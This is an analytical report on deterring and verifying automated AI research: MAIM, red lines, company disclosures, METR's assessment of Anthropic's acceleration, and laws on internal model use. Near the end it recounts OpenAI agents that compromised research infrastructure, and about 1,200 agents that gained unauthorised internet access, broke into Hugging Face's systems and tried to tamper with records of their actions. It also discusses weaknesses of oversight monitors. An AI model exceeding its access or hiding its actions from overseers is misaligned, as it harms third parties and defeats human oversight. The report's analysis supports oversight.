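Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended autonomous research as a usable red line. They wrote that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without people. Most projections place superintelligence months to years after the start of a recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja think is long enough to respond. If that proved too short, the inspections set up for MAIM could support an earlier red line.

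Hendrycks and Khoja also consider precise lines less important than the critics do. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. A rival could also learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who attacked, since the prospect of losing the project is discouraging no matter who causes the loss.

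The power grid is a poor parallel, however. Washington would know if an attack had blacked out American cities, and the uncertainty would be about how it would respond. With a recursion, a state may not know whether it has happened at all. A state can benefit from keeping a rival unsure how it would respond, but not from being unsure itself about what is happening in the rival's laboratories.

Anonymous sabotage has a similar drawback. It is safer for the attacker, but it weakens the warning that the ladder is supposed to deliver. A company whose training run fails may blame a software fault, and then the attack has delivered no warning. If the company suspects sabotage but can't identify the attacker, its government may blame the wrong state.

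The defenders' other main argument, that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, is largely right. A state that had never heard of the proposal could still panic at signs that a rival was pulling ahead, and agreed inspections or a shared understanding of the escalation ladder would make that less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, concede in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the risk of escalation rises in a race as well as under deterrence. They also expect any deterrence regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will undermine it. But under MAIM, governments would prepare sabotage and treat certain research as a reason for it, which may make them readier to act on a faulty report. Whether MAIM calms the race therefore depends on whether inspections are in place before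 governments are ready to attack.

### Spies in place of inspectors

Until inspectors arrive, rival states have to get the information through espionage. Espionage has one advantage over a company's public statements, because the company doesn't choose what spies see. A source inside a laboratory might learn whether researchers still read the AI agents' proposals, which satellite images can't show.

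But the access that lets an intruder read a laboratory's messages may also let him copy its model or tamper with its training. On the ladder, theft and sabotage rank as more serious than spying, yet a laboratory that discovers a break-in may be unable to tell which of the three the intruder intended. Arnold warned that watching a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets behind it. He also expected states to spread false information understating their progress, which would be a rational way to avoid sabotage.

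The United States and China also differ in how much they can learn about each other's research. Arnold judged that American laboratories had remarkably lax security, while Chinese ones were probably much harder to infiltrate. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but outsiders can learn little from these about how the companies use unpublished ones. If Arnold's judgment still holds, China may have a fairly accurate picture of American research while the United States has to guess, which would make the United States more likely to launch a mistaken attack.

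Better security would protect American models from theft but would also leave China less certain about what American companies were doing. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, concludes that supporters of MAIM might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could keep watching. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, want tighter security to keep powerful models away from terrorists. It would be hard to leave a weakness open to Chinese intelligence without leaving it open to others too.

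Espionage is also a poor way to reward restraint. A company that keeps people in charge of its research can't know whether foreign spies have noticed, or whether the spies' superiors believe them. The foreign government can't easily reveal what it knows without exposing its sources. An inspection gives both sides a shared record, so a state that holds back has more reason to expect that its rival will too.

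### Do governments think this way?

Mazarr found little sign in early 2026 that either the American or the Chinese government did. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. According to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which applying AI mattered as much as having the best model, and they did not expect sudden strategic defeat. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Either government could have secret plans, but those plans would not deter a rival that didn't know about them.

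Delaney gave MAIM a roughly 25% chance of describing what happens. He thought it 70% likely that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one analyst's guesses, but he takes the argument seriously and still doubts that the standoff is the default.

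In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This makes missile strikes on data centres easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence for MAIM, because Iran was already in a conflict and wasn't trying to stop an intelligence explosion.

Several American strategists now recommend preparing to survive sabotage rather than threatening it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He would also disperse and conceal parts of America's AI infrastructure so that no attack could destroy it. Concealment may remove a rival's hope of a successful first strike. But the promise of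 restraint is supposed to show the rival that nothing threatening is going on, and concealment makes that harder to see.

### How accurate, and how early?

How sure an attacker needs to be that a rival's recursion is real depends on the kind of sabotage. Suppose a government would lose 100 if the recursion ran to completion. Sabotage is worthwhile if the probability that the recursion is real, times the chance that the sabotage works, times 100, exceeds the cost of the sabotage. The table uses invented costs and chances to show the pattern.

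| Type of sabotage | Cost to the attacker | Chance that it works | How sure the attacker must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Open cyberattack | 10 | 30% | 33% |
| Missile strike | 60 | 70% | 86% |

Now suppose that the chance of a recursion is 5% before any report comes in. The government's spies would detect a real one 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. After an alarm, the probability of a recursion is only 32%, because harmless projects are much more common. That is high enough for covert interference but slightly too low for an open cyberattack. A missile strike would require the rate of false alarms to fall below 1%.

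These standards fall quickly as the feared loss grows. If the government thought it would lose 300 instead of 100, it would need to be only 29% sure before launching missiles. The same alarm would then be enough, even though about two in three such alarms are false. Even rational leaders could therefore have the hair trigger that critics worry about, if they believe the stakes are very high and have mediocre intelligence about their rival.

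The threatened state has to trust the alarm's accuracy too. In this example, it faces a 90% chance of setting off an alarm if it starts a recursion and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so holding back makes it much safer. If the chances were 50% and 30%, holding back would make it only a little safer, and it might decide to race and fortify its data centres.

The rival also needs the information early. On the accelerating path calculated by Chan and colleagues, a leader that starts eight months ahead of a rival working at today's pace doubles its lead after 13 to 14 months. If the rival needs three months to confirm a report and another three to escalate step by step, it needs the first reliable report by about month 7. The leader's models would then be only about a month further ahead than at the start, well within the error of current estimates of the gap. Tests of the models therefore couldn't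 provide the warning, which would have to come from evidence of how the laboratory was doing its research.

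## Can AI research be told apart from other uses of the same model?

A rival can treat a laboratory's way of doing research as a warning sign only if that research looks different from the laboratory's other uses of its models. Political scientists use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell a threatening use of a technology from a harmless one.

The idea goes back to Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 about states that arm to protect themselves and so frighten their neighbours into arming too. He argued that this spiral would almost disappear if weapons for defence looked different from weapons for attack. Peaceful states could then recognise one another, and they would have time to respond if a neighbour bought weapons for attack. Forts are clearly defensive because they can't be used to invade. Tanks are more ambiguous. Germany used them to break through the Ardennes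 in 1940, but France could have cut off the breakthrough with a well-placed reserve of tanks.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) applied the idea to technologies with both military and civilian uses, and studied attempts to limit 24 of them. They argue that distinguishability determines how closely inspectors have to look. Distinguishability depends on a technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A second variable, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector would see.

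Nuclear fuel plants are hard to tell apart from bomb factories, but states have accepted intrusive inspections of them because they have few other uses. Vaynman and Volpe found a "dead zone" for arms control among technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. Five technologies fell into it, including drones and cyber weapons. The only agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

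Internal research use does badly on both variables. It is hard to distinguish from other uses because it shares their model, chips and buildings. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking one of these could learn about the others, including how quickly a state can mobilise its compute. But Daley places frontier compute between missile silos and biotechnology, because a large cluster is at least a visible industrial site.

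Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the dead zone, but they were thinking of the difference between military and civilian AI, and the use that worries a rival here, AI research, is civilian. They also left means of production out of their 24 cases, and automated research is closer to a means of production than to a weapon. They noted that no agreements limit the technologies they left out, but that states had little to gain from limiting them. If an intelligence explosion is possible, states could gain a great deal from restraint, so the historical record is a weaker guide.

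How easily two uses can be told apart can also change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets were larger and still on open pads, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections. A company could keep its research agents in a separate data centre. It would no longer be able to move chips to wherever it needed them, and a rival would still have to check that nobody was doing research in the data centre that served customers.

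### Three requests to one model

Suppose three users ask the same model, running on the same chips, for a program that grades answers to math problems. A tutoring company wants to mark homework, the laboratory's safety team wants to catch models that reach the right answer by cheating, and its training team wants to reward the next model for correct answers.

| | Tutoring company | Safety team | Training team |
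|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Ordinary inference | Ordinary inference | Ordinary inference |
| Text processed | Pupils, lessons, marks | Model answers, signs of cheating, internal code | Model answers, rewards, internal code |
| Who gave the order | A customer with a paid account | A safety researcher, or an agent working for one | A training researcher, or an agent working for one |
| Where the result goes | The tutoring company's website | A report on the model's faults | The reward program, then the next model's parameters |

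The three requests are physically almost identical. Monitors may be able to tell training from inference by the activity on the chips, but all three requests are inference. Research agents may work through the night, when human customers are asleep, but many customers now run agents overnight too.

The text of a request is more informative. A reader could easily pick out the tutoring company's request but would find it harder to tell the safety team's from the training team's. Anyone who wanted to hide the purpose could ask for a plain grading program and add the internal details by hand afterwards. Requests from outside the company aren't necessarily harmless either, because the customer may be another AI developer building its next model.

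Company records would show which account or team requested the work. They are useful as long as the company is honest about its teams, but a manager can move a project to another team without changing the work. Tracing a task back to the original request also takes more steps when an agent splits a project into fifty tasks and hands them to other agents, none of which needs to be told what the project is for.

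The best way to tell the three apart is by where the code ends up, since only the training team's program changes the next model. But this is known only after the model has done the work, and it can change later. For example, the training team could copy the safety team's grader into its reward program without making a new request. An inspector would therefore have to follow a piece of code through the company's most closely guarded systems, possibly for months.

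### Why safety research is no safe category

The training team would have a good reason to copy that grader. Training the next model with a reward program that can spot cheating leads it to solve problems instead of gaming the test, which makes it more honest and better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, also had benefits beyond safety. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models follow human wishes, and it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

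The skills needed for safety research also overlap with those needed for other AI research. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment in which models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. Over a similar period of five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. IFP treats the result as evidence that AI is getting better at choosing which research to pursue, and therefore that full automation is closer. A rival could read it the same way, even though the experiment was about safety.

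An agreement that limited capabilities research but exempted safety research would encourage companies to relabel projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing banned research from "controlled" research, which stays legal but is monitored. Inspectors would watch an organisation more closely if its legitimate work resembled banned work. This is more realistic than trusting labels, but Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban, and inspectors could not start until that was decided.

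Some cases are easy to classify. Making a training run cheaper is capabilities research, and checking whether a finished model will help someone make a pathogen is mostly safety research. When diplomats between the two world wars despaired of defining offensive weapons, the British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly fell on one side of the line even if nobody could draw it precisely. The same is true of AI research, but much of a frontier laboratory's daily work, such as building graders, tests and tools for reading a model's reasoning, falls between capabilities and safety research.

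### The Beijing red line

An early attempt to draw a line came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, said that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross this line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

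The statement covers what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could build its successor unaided would cross the line even if nobody ever let it try. But the statement doesn't specify how much human assistance is enough, and a researcher who approves an agent's plan and starts the job has arguably provided both approval and assistance. The statement also called for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Governments would then learn which systems exist, but not what a company's staff do with them.

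Later meetings dealt with enforcement, then with other dangers. In Venice in September 2024, participants looked for ways to prevent breaches of the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to satisfy their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. The London declaration of 2026 focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse by groups outside government. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions loss of control over autonomous systems only as one of the challenges ahead.

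The idea of red lines also spread beyond these meetings. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement and gave unauthorised self-replication as an example of behaviour to prohibit. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines. CGTN (2025) reported examples including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and cyberattacks, and the organisers also wanted a line on self-improvement. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), TC260, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, has described "recursive self-improvement" as a trend that AI already shows. Although describing the trend is far from limiting it, an official body that does so may be easier to engage on a definition.

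### Five possible lines

The question became more practical in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, or deliberately limit its speed without necessarily stopping it. IFP called the term vague and proposed setting thresholds in advance, beyond which companies would have an incentive to move people and compute from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. It listed many things worth measuring but left the thresholds for later. Companies have set some thresholds for their own safety decisions, but a rival government needs ones that still work when a company wants to evade them.

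Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to draw the line at full autonomy, where research labour depends on the supply of chips and no longer on people. This line excludes research that is almost fully automated. If agents did 95% of the work and people's remaining 5% took as long as before, each person's output could rise as much as twentyfold without crossing the line. A company could also avoid crossing it indefinitely by having one employee approve the agents' plan every morning.

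A limit on the share of research that AI leads would apply earlier and show the trend, but this share is a poor measure of speed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is only one of the inputs. The share is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the limit is 50% and AI leads 600 of a company's 1,000 projects. The company could comply by adding 200 small projects led by people, without cutting any of its agents' work. It could also name a person as leader of each project.

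Compute is easier to count. One could limit the share of a company's chips that run research agents, or the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones, a figure IFP wants companies to publish. Either measure would detect a very large number of automated researchers. But the agents' compute can grow quickly even if their share stays fixed. If total compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's spending on it has grown, a company that keeps its agents at 10% will give them sixteen times as much compute after two years. More efficient models would let it run even more agents on that compute.

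Important research can also take little compute. Scher cites a 2025 analysis of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a standard AI chip. A company still has to test such techniques in larger models, and those tests are easier to see. Daley thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now. But better algorithms could let a training run below a compute limit produce what the limit was meant to prevent, and models can gain abilities without a new training run by reasoning for longer. A company determined to evade the limit could also run its research agents through what look like customer accounts.

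The frequency of human review is the measure most closely related to who is in charge, but it indicates little about the quality of the review. If agents propose 10,000 changes a day and 20 people review them all in eight-hour shifts, each change gets less than a minute. Ten minutes each would take more than 200 reviewers. A company could also meet a review quota by bundling many changes into one decision or by giving reviewers a summary that another model wrote. Planting known faults among the proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch would reveal more.

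Excellent review would make the developers less likely to lose control of their AI, but that is only half of what a rival fears. A rival that expects the leader to use a well-controlled AI against it may find competent supervision more worrying, because it makes the project more likely to succeed.

The measured speed of AI progress comes closest to what a rival fears, because a sudden acceleration matters whatever its cause. But speed alone doesn't show whether automation caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The length of task that AI can complete began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. By Epoch AI's count,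 the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. An alarm set at one and a half times the earlier speed on that index would have gone off in 2024, before AI agents could do much of the research.

The result also depends on which model one counts. According to a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored above the company's earlier trend, but its Claude Opus 4.7 was within the margin of error of that trend. A company could meet a speed limit by testing only the models it releases and keeping the faster-improving ones internal, and outsiders would struggle to notice. METR, a group that tests AI models, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's own assessment relied substantially on evidence that isn't public, including internal monitoring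 for signs of acceleration.

A company that wanted to cross any one of the five lines could do so, but together they would be harder to evade. Adding small human-led projects would lower AI's share of research but wouldn't reduce the compute that agents use. Keeping the best model out of the tests would hide its speed, but heavy use by staff would still leave records. A workable definition would probably combine the total compute used by research agents (not their share), how often reviewers catch planted faults, and the best internal model's scores. Satellites can't measure any of these, so the company would have to supply the data or let someone in to collect it.

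## What do companies disclose about it now, and who checks?

Outsiders learn about automated AI research mainly from the companies that do it. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report.

The alternative is to test the models that anyone can buy, but these tests are becoming less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview handled tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to find the limit. METR's *AI R&D-relevant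 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Even a perfect test of what a model can do wouldn't show how much a company's staff rely on the model. Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside the companies can settle how much AI is speeding up its own development.

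### Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published its first figures for the three things it wants the public to track. The most quoted figure is that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published the same day by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. Claude counts as leading a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaboration" level or higher, but none was at AL5.

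To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level.

The same account gives a starting point of under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. Both could be right, and either way nearly all of the rise took place within half a year. It looks so steep partly because of where the line between collaboration and AI-led work is drawn. If agents went from needing one correction on a typical task to needing none, many tasks would cross that line at about the same time, although AI would be doing only slightly more of the work.

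A bigger weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. Work logs fully record what an agent did but often contain little about the conversation in which two researchers decided what to try, so the ratings may overstate AI's part. People outside the company could check this with fairly little effort by rating a random sample of the same tasks and comparing their ratings with Claude's.

Anthropic's figures on oversight have a similar problem. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so most serious. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot, and readers can't tell which from the published rate.

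The third set of figures shows how Anthropic divided its compute between AI development and safety research in one week of July. The company cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the split understates the effort it puts into safety. One week is also a short sample, because Anthropic can reassign its chips at any time.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI measures how much its researchers use agents. Before June 2026, its agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The company's November report says the median had reached $2,400 by October. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

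These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends all day on a dead end adds as much to them as one that solves the problem. Completion rates are more useful. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without help, finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

In the September version of this measurement, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the remaining tasks probably include a larger share with a clear test of success, which tend to suit agents. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. As they learn what agents are good at, the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. It can also stay flat while agents improve, if researchers start handing over harder tasks. For tasks of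 four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction, which fits the company's statement that people still set the priorities. But a decision about what to research may take one paragraph, while the resulting code takes thousands of lines, so a word count understates the importance of planning. Some less formal evidence is harder to dismiss, such as researchers posting fewer requests to one of the main internal help channels and one team ending its help sessions for lack of demand.

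OpenAI's account of restricting its own research is the most useful part for anyone designing limits on AI research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service used for training and brought it back under tighter rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it moved Astra, its most capable class of model, into more secure research environments because Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, so by these figures the total fell by about 2%.

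OpenAI concluded that under new controls, compute will naturally flow into other research. A rival that had negotiated a limit on the strongest model would therefore want to know how the company used the chips freed by that limit. OpenAI published this conclusion voluntarily, and it says governments should require all such companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

Chinese companies have published other kinds of information, such as the stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai and the models that several companies release for download. An analyst can't tell from either how much of the research was done by AI agents.

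### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders have examined these questions at length from inside a company only once. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

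METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

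When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of its tests, which makes recent scores less reliable. METR adds that the link between such scores and broader abilities is uncertain.

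METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included, so a foreign government that follows American releases closely could have missed it until METR published. The finding also surprised well-informed people such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times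 this year.

Doubling overall progress also requires a much larger change in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If AI sped up only the methods, they must have arrived two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter about equally in finding those methods:

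$$\text{rate of new methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experimental compute}}$$

With the same compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra estimates roughly ten times, because keeping up the new pace takes more work as the easy ideas run out. Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff average about twelve times. But the four-to-nine range depends heavily on the assumption that the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour. If it grew with the 0.7th power, the range would fall to about three to five times.

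Kwa (2026), a colleague at METR, reached a lower figure from different evidence. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa put this increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. "Twice as fast" could therefore describe very different daily work in the laboratory, and a rival trying to predict the next year would care a great deal about which description is right.

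### Why the best evidence stayed secret

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

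METR listed what it had seen but couldn't discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic understandably considers these valuable. If a competitor knew that one stage of training had improved five times as much as another, it would know where to put its own researchers. If it knew which bottleneck was holding Anthropic back, it could try to remove the same one first. Even a forecast might give it an idea of which methods work.

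The same details would be the most useful to a foreign government, because an official in Beijing who wanted to know whether progress would speed up or stall would ask about bottlenecks first. But Chinese AI companies are among the "other developers" from whom Anthropic wants to withhold these details, and sharing them with the Chinese government would carry some risk that those companies would get them too. That leaves METR's conclusion, and METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

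Releasing everything wouldn't settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as its own about how to combine it. Both groups had the same data and weeks of conversation, so a foreign agency that could read the documents but not talk to the staff would probably do worse.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR has therefore not confirmed the compute figures that Anthropic published in September. The division of compute was one of the three things that Anthropic had said the public should be able to track.

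Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence. American lawmakers could then see it without helping Chinese companies, provided nobody leaked it. A rival state would gain little, and might reasonably assume that American officials now knew something important about the pace of AI that it didn't.

### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, meeting the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI doing research and not, for example, faster growth in compute.

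Anthropic's public statements on the subject haven't always been easy to rely on. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

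In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in a private version that METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

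METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

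The company need not have acted in bad faith, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a foreign analyst who trusted the August sentence would have thought the company was further from the threshold than its own estimate indicated. A yes or no doesn't show how close the company is, and the word "expect" gives the company a lot of freedom over when to say yes. Publishing the estimate with its range would have been more informative, and wouldn't obviously have helped a competitor.

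The company's motives are also unclear. Its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down, which gave Anthropic a reason to stress how fast AI was progressing. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress but worry about regulation. A rival could dismiss almost any figure as the product of one of these motives.

### What the law requires

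The law requires some disclosure. Kwon and Casper compared two American state laws, the European Union's rules and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. The two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are the most explicit about internal use. They require large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of these risks every quarter.

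Companies must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California protects certain employees who raise concerns. New York requires companies to register every two years, so officials at least know which companies to monitor.

Companies have to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" internally. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can decide whether a hundred engineers using a new model for a week counts. It also decides which changes to a model are large enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes every day through further training and new tools. By March it may have become much more capable, although each change was too small to report.

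The quarterly summaries leave out the underlying test results, and neither state has a way to verify them. They also cover catastrophic risk, not the speed of research. A company with well-controlled agents could send an accurate summary without mentioning that the agents had doubled its rate of progress, which is what a rival state would most want to know.

Europe's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", so it probably applies to internal models in the EU. It exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes and those built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of a commercial product shouldn't qualify for the research exemption. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies give regulators a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only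 internally, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and even models. But the bill's penalty is a ban on deployment, defined as giving access to someone outside the company, so it would not affect a company that never releases a model. Officials would also need to know that a model existed before they could ask for it. Kwon and Casper found this problem across the rules they studied, because regulators often need the information to establish their right to it.

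Incident reports can reveal some of what companies do internally, but only after something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues recount how roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take cyberattack tests separately, set up a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Outsiders learned a good deal about OpenAI's internal work from this incident, but they might never have heard of the tests if the agents had stayed inside the test environment.

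American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. None of these AI laws provides for oversight nearly as strict, and none gives other countries any rights. California, for instance, may pass its reports to the federal government but has no duty to share them with a foreign one.

### Examiners by invitation

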